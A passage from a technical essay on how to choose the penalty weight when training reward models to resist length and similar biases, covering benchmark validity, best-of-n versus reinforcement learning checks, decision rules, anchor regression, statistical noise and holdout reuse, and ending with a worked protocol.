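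The change in correlation is small compared with a 10% reduction in length. If the relation is linear, the effect of length relative to the other variation in the scores fell by only about 16%. Optimization can magnify such a difference, but the correlation also only roughly predicts what the policy will learn. It pools responses to different prompts, whereas the policy gains nothing when the reward model gives higher scores to every response to some prompts. The penalty could therefore have reduced the preference for length within prompts by either more or less than the pooled correlation suggests.

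The comparison with the baseline has other weaknesses. Li and colleagues don't make clear whether the baseline is the starting policy or a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. If it is the starting policy, the gain includes the general effect of reinforcement learning. The judge's instructions also list conciseness as a criterion, so shorter answers may have won partly because they were short. With ArenaHard's 500 prompts, a 54.3% win rate is only about two standard errors above 50%.

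AlpacaEval gives a more useful comparison. It reports a raw win rate against a GPT-4 model and a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long. The table shows results for policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Skywork is an open reward model without a length penalty, and PoE is another method for reducing length bias.

| Reward model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
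|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information penalty | 31.3% | 19.7% |
| Skywork | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| PoE | 26.6% | 11.4% |
| InfoRM | 25.2% | 11.0% |
| ALBM | 26.8% | 10.6% |

The penalized policy leads Skywork by 1.9 points before the length correction and 6.5 points after it. The correction still lowers the penalized policy's win rate by 11.6 points, compared with 16.2 for Skywork, so the penalty seems to have reduced the advantage from length without removing it. With a weaker starting policy, Skywork had the higher raw win rate (10.2% against 9.5%) but the lower length-controlled win rate (3.9% against 5.5%).

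The penalized policy also averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, 3.4 points above the baseline. TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, accounts for 2.6 of those points. The penalized policy scored 55.9% on it, compared with 32.6% for the baseline and 47% to 52% for several policies trained with other reward models. Some of the TriviaQA gain may reflect how the policies format short answers. On the other eight benchmarks, the average gain was 0.9 points.

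In a further experiment with a clearer control, Li and colleagues added their penalty to the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Compared with ordinary DPO, the penalty shortened responses by 2% for one starting policy and 7% for the other, and raised the win rate against the starting policy by 5.0 and 6.6 points. All of these policies still lost to their starting policies more often than they won, so the penalty limited the damage from training on that dataset, but training with it didn't improve on the starting policy.

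None of this helps much in choosing a weight, because Li and colleagues ran all these experiments at $\lambda=1$.

### How well benchmarks predict the policy

Choosing a weight by benchmark accuracy would be reasonable if accuracy predicted how good the resulting policy is. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2*, using a benchmark in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct response out of four. They scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each model to select the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87.

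The result differed for reinforcement learning, where reward models with higher benchmark scores did not reliably produce better policies. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models and averaged their performance over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had suitable training prompts produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, even though the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. The reward model with the highest benchmark score came from a different lineage and did best of the 17 in best-of-16 selection, but the policy trained against it scored only 54.5.

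The published scores give the following correlations with PPO performance.

| Reward models included | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 performance |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Without three deliberately bad ones | −0.72 | −0.54 |
| Nine with matching lineage and prompts | −0.26 | −0.11 |

The positive correlation over all 17 models depends on the three bad ones, which Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences. Without them it turns negative, mainly because the models from another lineage score well on the benchmark and badly in PPO. The last row is most relevant to choosing a penalty weight, since the candidates will normally share a base model and training prompts. The benchmark did not help rank the nine models in that row. However, their correlation of −0.26 is not evidence that better reward models produce worse policies, because there are so few models and their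 policies are only 1.2 points apart.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of optimized policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after RLHF. This is a particular concern for methods whose developers used that benchmark to choose the penalty weight.

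Better test sets may improve the prediction. For a fixed budget, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* recommends adding more responses per prompt rather than more prompts. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* supports this recommendation. Its benchmark compares one correct solution with many incorrect ones, and the scores correlate strongly with the results of optimized policies. These studies concern general quality, though. Balanced accuracy or a bias-perturbed test might still predict how far an attribute will spread, even if neither predicts how capable the policy will be.

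### Best-of-n or full training

Best-of-$n$ takes much less work than reinforcement learning because the developer generates the responses once and reuses them for every weight. For each additional reward model, the developer only has to score those responses and judge the quality of any newly selected ones. Reinforcement learning needs a new run for each weight, and preferably several. Seven weights, two values of $\beta$ and three random seeds make 42 runs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a full training run the gold standard for evaluating a reward model but prohibitively expensive.

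The cheaper check applies much less pressure. If no scores are tied, the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the starting policy is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.8 for $n=16$ and 2.9 for $n=50$. Reaching 10 would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. Best-of-$n$ also can't select what the starting policy never writes. A phrase that appears in 1% of its responses can appear in at most 15% of best-of-16 selections, however large the bonus, while reinforcement learning could make it universal.

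Small differences between reward models are therefore hard to detect with best-of-$n$. Lu and colleagues used it to compare their reward model with an ordinary one, selecting from eight responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. The responses their model selected averaged 1,611 characters, compared with 1,667 for the ordinary model, and had a length-controlled win rate of 49.9%, compared with 48.3%. With 805 prompts, a difference of 1.6 points could well be due to chance.

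Clear drift under best-of-$n$ is a good reason to doubt a weight, since reinforcement learning will probably amplify it. A lack of drift is weaker evidence that the weight is sound. A developer can use best-of-$n$ to narrow the list, then train policies for two or three of the remaining weights, with the unpenalized reward model as a control. Those runs should use the $\beta$ and training length planned for the final policy. Keeping the later checkpoints also helps to show any decline from overoptimization. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run, which suits their comparison but can hide such a decline.

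### Finding an independent judge

Any bias in the judge also biases the quality measurements. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A policy that has only learned to write longer responses will then win about 60% of comparisons with its starting point, and the developer will again favour a weak penalty. A judge that dislikes long answers will instead lead the developer to favour too strong a penalty.

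Telling a judge to ignore length doesn't guarantee that it will. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to let length influence its evaluation in their discrimination experiment, but they don't name the judge for the length experiment. A separate reward model may not be independent either, especially if its training data contain the same bias. In the gold-model experiments, any preference the gold model had for length counted as true quality by definition.

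The judge's model family can also matter. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. It therefore makes sense to use a judge from a different family than the policy and the reward model, and to run it on the bias-perturbed pairs first.

People can share the bias too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer long responses and says this is why length-controlled evaluation has become common. Controlling for length can overcorrect when the extra text is useful. People can instead compare only responses of similar length, although a strong penalty may leave few matching pairs. Tasks with checkable answers don't depend on a judge's preferences.

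## From measurements to a choice of weight

A developer may have half a dozen measurements for each penalty weight, and one weight will rarely be best on all of them. A stronger penalty usually lowers in-distribution accuracy and, up to a point, raises accuracy on conflict pairs. The developer needs a decision rule to trade one against the other, and each of the common rules contains a number that can't be determined from the training data.

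### Four decision rules

Let $\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)$ be the in-distribution accuracy of the reward model $r_\lambda$, and let $A_\lambda$ and $C_\lambda$ be its accuracy on agreement pairs and conflict pairs. $D(\lambda)$ measures how strongly the model's standardized scores depend on the attribute.

An accuracy budget picks the most invariant model that loses at most $\delta$ in distribution:

$$\hat\lambda=\arg\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda} D(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Acc}(0)-\delta.$$

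Fairness research has used this rule to set penalties on a classifier's dependence on a protected attribute such as sex. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) selects the fairest model among those that keep at least 95% of an ordinary model's accuracy. A drawback of the rule is that it allows more bias in the model when the training data is more biased, because invariance then reduces accuracy more. In the two-feature model with $\mu=1$, the 95% rule leaves an attribute weight of only 0.02 when the training agreement rate is 0.8, but 0.26 when the rate is 0.9.

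A dependence tolerance reverses the roles and picks the most accurate model whose dependence is at most $\tau$:

$$\hat\lambda=\arg\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} \mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\lambda)\le\tau.$$

According to *OmniFair* (2021), accuracy is highest at $\lambda=0$, so the developer keeps the unpenalized model if it meets the fairness tolerance and otherwise looks for roughly the smallest penalty weight that does. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) finds that weight by binary search, training a model at the midpoint of an interval and testing the fairness constraints on held-out data. If no test rejects them, the search continues in the lower half. Seven runs shrink the interval to 1/128 of its width, provided that dependence falls steadily as the weight rises. Like any rule based on failing to reject, this search tends to select too weak a penalty when the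 evaluation set is small.

Makar and colleagues also begin with a test. They compute the MMD on each validation fold, discard every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero in a t-test, and keep the best performer among the rest. They use held-out folds because a model can overfit the penalty, which makes the MMD on the training data lower than the true one. But their MMD estimate can't be negative, so its average over folds will exceed zero even for an independent model. The t-test may therefore reject too often. The permutation test described earlier avoids this problem.

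They also prove a bound that relates the tolerance to extra loss. If the MMD (not squared) is at most $\tau$ on data where label and attribute are uncorrelated, the expected loss on any target that differs only in that correlation is at most $2\tau$ higher. A developer who could accept an extra loss of 0.1 would set $\tau=0.05$. However, the proof requires the representation to determine the label exactly, and human preferences are too noisy for that.

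### Meeting a tolerance during training

A developer can also adjust $\lambda$ while the reward model trains. After each update, the weight rises if the measured dependence $D_t$ is above the tolerance and falls if it is below:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\,(D_t-\tau)\}.$$

With a step size of $\eta=0$, the penalty stays fixed. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives an example in which no fixed coefficient in the sweep hits the 70% target. Each coefficient either violates the constraint or overshoots the target and loses accuracy, whereas the adjusted weight reaches the target for a broad range of step sizes.

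This would remove some of the arbitrariness of $\lambda$, whose effect depends on the number of length bins and other details, but it still requires choosing $\tau$. Alternating between the two kinds of update can also make training slow or unstable, as *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) warns. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) updates its multipliers after each epoch, which would allow very few adjustments for a reward model trained for one or two epochs. Updating every few dozen batches seems more sensible, with $D_t$ averaged over several batches to reduce noise.

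A developer can avoid choosing $\delta$ or $\tau$ by ranking the candidates. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) ranks them by validation loss and by their worst constraint violation, then combines the two ranks. This guarantees that no other candidate is better than the chosen one on both measures, but the paper reports that none of the heuristics it analysed was perfect. For a penalty sweep, the ranks can be nearly uninformative. If every increase in $\lambda$ raises the loss and lowers the violation, the two rankings are exact opposites, and the choice depends only on which weights the developer put in the grid.

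### Rules based on the agreement rate

The other two rules start from the target's agreement rate. A worst-case rule considers a range of rates and picks

$$\hat\lambda=\arg\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \min_{\rho\in[\rho_{\text{low}},\,\rho_{\text{high}}]}\big(\rho A_\lambda+(1-\rho)C_\lambda\big).$$

The expression in brackets is linear in $\rho$, so its minimum is at one end of the range and the developer only has to check two values. In the two-feature model, the best attribute weight is zero whenever the range includes one half. If the whole range lies above one half, the best weight is the optimal weight for its lower end. A range from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore gives $w=0.20$, and raising the upper end to 0.95 would not change the weight.

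An average-case rule instead gives each possible rate a probability and maximizes expected accuracy. Because accuracy is linear in $\rho$, this is just the accuracy at the average rate, as it was for averages over sources, and the rule becomes

$$\hat\lambda=\arg\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\big(\bar\rho A_\lambda+(1-\bar\rho)C_\lambda\big),\qquad \bar\rho=\mathbb{E}[\rho].$$

The choice of weight depends only on the expected rate, so a developer who is certain the rate is 0.65 should choose the same weight as one who thinks 0.5 and 0.8 are equally likely. In the two-feature model with $\mu=1$, that weight is $w=\log(0.65/0.35)/2=0.31$.

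The next table applies each rule to the two-feature model, trained at an agreement rate of 0.8. The last column inverts the formula to give the expected agreement rate for which the chosen weight would be best.

| Rule | $w$ | Accuracy at 0.8 | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at 0.2 | Implied expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in-distribution accuracy | 0.69 | 88.8% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 0.80 |
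| Most invariant within 1 point | 0.36 | 87.8% | 82.6% | 77.5% | 0.67 |
| Best average, expected rate 0.65 | 0.31 | 87.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 0.65 |
| Most accurate with at most 10 points between slices | 0.21 | 86.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 0.60 |
| Best worst case from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.50 |

Choosing a weight therefore implicitly assumes something about deployment. For example, a developer who accepts a one-point loss of accuracy because it sounds reasonable is assuming that the attribute will agree with quality in about 67% of future pairs. It seems better to start with the agreement rate, because people can more easily judge whether 67% is plausible than whether $\lambda$ should be 1 or 3.

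Expected accuracy doesn't account for how much a policy will exploit the remaining bonus. At $w=0.31$ the bonus is 0.62 on the scale that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss. Under the formula for a fully optimized policy with $\beta=0.1$, a bonus of this size would raise a phrase's frequency from 10% of responses to 98%. A developer who plans that much optimization has reason to choose a stronger penalty than the average-case rule gives.

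### Anchor regression

For linear regression, the link between the penalty and the assumed shift is exact. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, consider training data that fall into groups, such as measurements from different places or dates. The variable that records the group is the anchor, $S$. Nothing else in the model may influence it. If $e$ is the prediction error, their method minimizes

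$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-\mathbb{E}[e\mid S])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[e\mid S])^2\big].$$

The first term measures how much the error varies within groups, and the second measures how much its average varies between groups. At $\gamma=1$ they add up to the ordinary mean squared error. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes a model whose average error differs from group to group, so it acts as the invariance penalty.

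Their main theorem is that this penalized loss equals the worst expected squared error over a set of shifted distributions. The shifts move the variables in the same directions as the anchor does in the training data, and their squared size is at most $\gamma$ times that of the anchor's shifts in those data.

In one of the paper's examples, the anchor moves a predictor by +1 or −1, and a hidden variable affects both the predictor and the outcome. Setting $\gamma=5$ best protects against predictor shifts of up to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The example's equations imply the following squared errors.

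| Penalty | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1$ (ordinary regression) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| $\gamma=5$ | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| $\gamma\to\infty$ (full invariance) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Full invariance beats $\gamma=5$ only for shifts above about 3.5, and at the moderate shift of 1.8 it is worse than ordinary regression. The direction of the shift also matters. In the example above, full invariance recovers the predictor's true causal effect on the outcome. In another example, the shift affects the hidden variable instead, and predicting with the true causal effect does worse than both ordinary regression and $\gamma=5$ at every size of shift.

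Even so, Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation rather than computing it from theory. The developer picks a quantile of the loss across groups, such as the 90th percentile, and chooses the $\gamma$ that minimizes it, keeping each group entirely in the training part or entirely in the test part. They tested this by predicting hourly bike rentals from the weather, with the day as the anchor. The best $\gamma$ was about 0.35 for the 5th percentile of daily error and about 2 for the 90th, where it improved on ordinary regression by 10%. A developer who cares about days with large errors therefore wants a stronger penalty than one who cares about days with small errors. The procedure works only if future differences between groups resemble past ones.

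The theorem doesn't apply to reward models, which are non-linear and use a different loss. Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that for non-linear models, the set of shifts a given $\gamma$ guards against is harder to describe. Length would also make a poor anchor, because the writer of a response decides its length and content together. The annotator pool or the date of collection fits the definition of an anchor better.

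### When the attribute partly reflects quality

The analysis so far assumes that the attribute deserves no credit. If it does deserve some, a developer can penalize it too much. Suppose longer answers are truly better in 65% of pairs wherever people use the reward model, because they contain detail that the user needs. In the two-feature model with $\mu=1$, accuracy is then 85.2% at $w=0.31$ and 84.1% at $w=0$, where the model ignores length. This loss is small, but it grows when content is harder to judge. At $\mu=0.5$, ignoring length lowers accuracy from 72.3% to 69.1%. Penalizing length so much that $w$ becomes negative does more damage. The marginal penalty that pushed $w$ to −0.6 in the earlier example would reduce accuracy to 75.7% at $\mu=1$.

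Makar and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that changing the attribute doesn't change the label. Their result that an MMD constraint never excludes the best predictor depends on that assumption. The assumption seems safe for a flattering phrase, but it fails for length whenever adding a missing step makes an answer both longer and better.

Two kinds of edited pair can help to tell padding from detail. Adding sentences that contribute nothing should leave the score unchanged, while removing a step that the user needs should lower it. As $\lambda$ rises, the reward for padding should ideally disappear well before the reward for including the needed step, and the usable weights lie between those two points. If both rewards disappear together, length is too broad an attribute to penalize, and no weight will remove one reward while keeping the other. It may then work better to penalize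 dependence on a direct rating of padding from annotators or a language model.

Careful annotators can also estimate how much of the correlation is legitimate, though they may share the original annotators' bias. If they still prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs after checking both responses for correctness, an expected rate of 50% is probably too low.

### How much of a difference is noise

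Every rule so far treats the measurements as exact. With 500 validation pairs and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{500}}\approx 1.6\text{ points}.$$

If 100 of those are conflict pairs and the model ranks 75% of them correctly, the standard error on the conflict pairs is 4.3 points. Balanced accuracy then has a standard error of about 2.3 points. In the two-feature model, going from $w=0.36$ to full invariance raises balanced accuracy by only 1.5 points. Reducing the standard error on the conflict pairs to one point would take almost 1,900 of them, which would require more than 9,000 ordinary validation pairs at an agreement rate of 0.8.

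Choosing the highest-scoring model also adds bias, as it did for the best policy runs. Among 20 equally good models with independent errors of 1.6 points, the highest scorer will on average look 3 points better than it is. In practice the errors are correlated, because all the models are tested on the same pairs and a hard batch lowers every score. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias is about 1.5 points, still more than many of the gains that papers on these penalties report.

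Testing models on the same pairs also makes comparisons more precise, as long as the developer compares the results pair by pair. Suppose two reward models score 85% and 83% on the same 500 pairs. Treating the scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 2.3 points. But on most pairs the models are both right or both wrong, and those pairs don't contribute to the difference. If one model alone is right on 30 pairs and the other alone is right on 20, the standard error is about $\sqrt{30+20}/500$, or 1.4 points. Models trained with neighbouring penalty weights tend to disagree on few pairs, so comparisons between them gain the most precision. When several pairs share a prompt, or are two edited copies of one original, the developer should resample them as a group because they aren't independent.

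None of these standard errors includes the randomness of training. Training again at the same weight with a different random seed will give a somewhat different reward model. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two weights has a standard error of 1.4 points with one run each and 0.8 with three. Using the same three seeds for every weight may reduce this further. The developer should select the weight using the average over seeds, but also check the individual runs, because an average can hide a run that collapsed. Five weights with three seeds each require 15 runs, which would take about 17 hours at the training speed Li and colleagues report.

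### Reusing a test set

Correcting for 20 candidates is easy if the developer fixed all 20 in advance, but much harder if earlier results influence what the developer tries next, such as adding weights between 1 and 3 because 1 and 3 looked good. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give an extreme example in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes and unrelated labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. They then kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough on both the training set and the holdout set, and built a classifier from the 500 most strongly correlated. It was over 63% accurate on the 10,000 holdout examples.

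Their remedy, Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, it compares the answers on the training set and the holdout set. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with some noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment above, it correctly reported that the classifier was no better than chance, to within its threshold.

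Dwork and colleagues prove that this works with any second dataset in place of the training set, so a developer could use the tuning pairs that have guided the sweep. The method is less useful for choosing a penalty weight because their experiment used a threshold of 4 points, which is larger than most differences between neighbouring weights, and because the proven guarantee is very loose. To keep 20 answers within 5 points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 4.5 million holdout pairs, even with the smallest possible budget. If the developer fixes the 20 models before looking at the holdout pairs, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 1,340.

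A simpler precaution, based on another of their results, is to limit how many questions the developer answers with the holdout set. If the developer has seen $k$ yes-or-no answers from it, the chance of a misleading result on the next question is at most $2^k$ times what it would be on fresh data. One question, such as whether the chosen model meets the tolerance, therefore at most doubles the risk, while ten could in principle multiply it by 1,024. Reuse is a larger problem for public benchmarks because many groups tune on them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that keeps competition leaderboards accurate under repeated submissions.

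### A protocol

For example, a developer might have preference pairs in which the longer response won 70% of the time, and want a reward model for training a general assistant.

The developer first chooses length as the attribute to penalise, and flattery and formatting as attributes to track. To describe the expected shift, they write down an agreement rate for length of 0.55, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 0.7. They can rely on judgement for this, but a small sample helps. If careful annotators compare 400 pairs of responses from the starting policy, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough, because in the two-feature model, choosing the weight using 0.60 instead of 0.55 loses only 0.1 points of accuracy. However, 400 labels would be far too few to compare the weights directly.

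Next, the developer fixes the decision rule, the grid and the seeds before training anything. Here the rule is to choose the weight with the best average at a rate of 0.55, and the grid has five weights with three seeds each. A model qualifies only if it still detects missing steps about as well as the unpenalized one. The developer also decides to settle near-ties in favour of the stronger penalty, because policy training will magnify any remaining bonus.

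The sweep then uses one set of edited pairs for tuning. Each pair has two copies, one with the attribute added to the better response and one with it added to the worse response. The next table shows an invented result, with accuracies from the two-feature model. The strongest penalty also removes some information about content.

| $\lambda$ | Agreement pairs | Conflict pairs | Accuracy at 0.7 | Accuracy at 0.55 | Accuracy at 0.4 |
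|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 71.9% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.3 | 90.3% | 75.8% | 86.0% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 78.8% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 86.4% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| 10 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |

Choosing by in-distribution accuracy alone would give $\lambda=0$, and allowing a one-point drop in that accuracy would give $\lambda=1$. The developer's rule puts $\lambda=3$ just ahead of $\lambda=1$, but a paired comparison has a standard error of about 0.3 points even with 1,000 original pairs, so the two are nearly tied. The developer therefore applies the rule for near-ties, which selects $\lambda=3$. If resources allow, the developer also trains short trial policies against the reward models for $\lambda=0$, 1 and 3, having decided in advance how much drift would overturn the choice.

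After that, the developer reports results once, on a second set of edited pairs not used in the sweep. This set should use new wordings from a different language model and include a kind of bias that nobody has looked at yet, such as invented citations. The developer publishes the result even if it is disappointing. Going back to try $\lambda=1$ would turn the second set into another tuning set, and a valid estimate would then require a third.

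The unpenalized baseline should get the same search budget. Three of the 15 runs are already at $\lambda=0$, so the developer uses 12 more to tune the baseline's learning rate and training length, and selects among them by the same rule on the same tuning pairs. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization* reports equal computation budgets for the methods it compares. Equal budgets also give both methods a similar chance of a lucky run.

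The developer publishes the whole sweep, including failed runs, with accuracy on agreement and conflict pairs for every weight and seed. A reader who expects a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.55 can then use the two accuracies to work out which weight they would prefer, without training any models.

Finally, the developer labels any result that relied on information from the target. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) marks a version of one baseline "Oracle" wherever it appears, because its settings were tuned on the true disparity between groups. A reward-model paper could do the same for a weight chosen on labelled policy responses. If the 400 comparisons from the starting policy informed the expected agreement rate, the developer should disclose them too, since another team may not have them.
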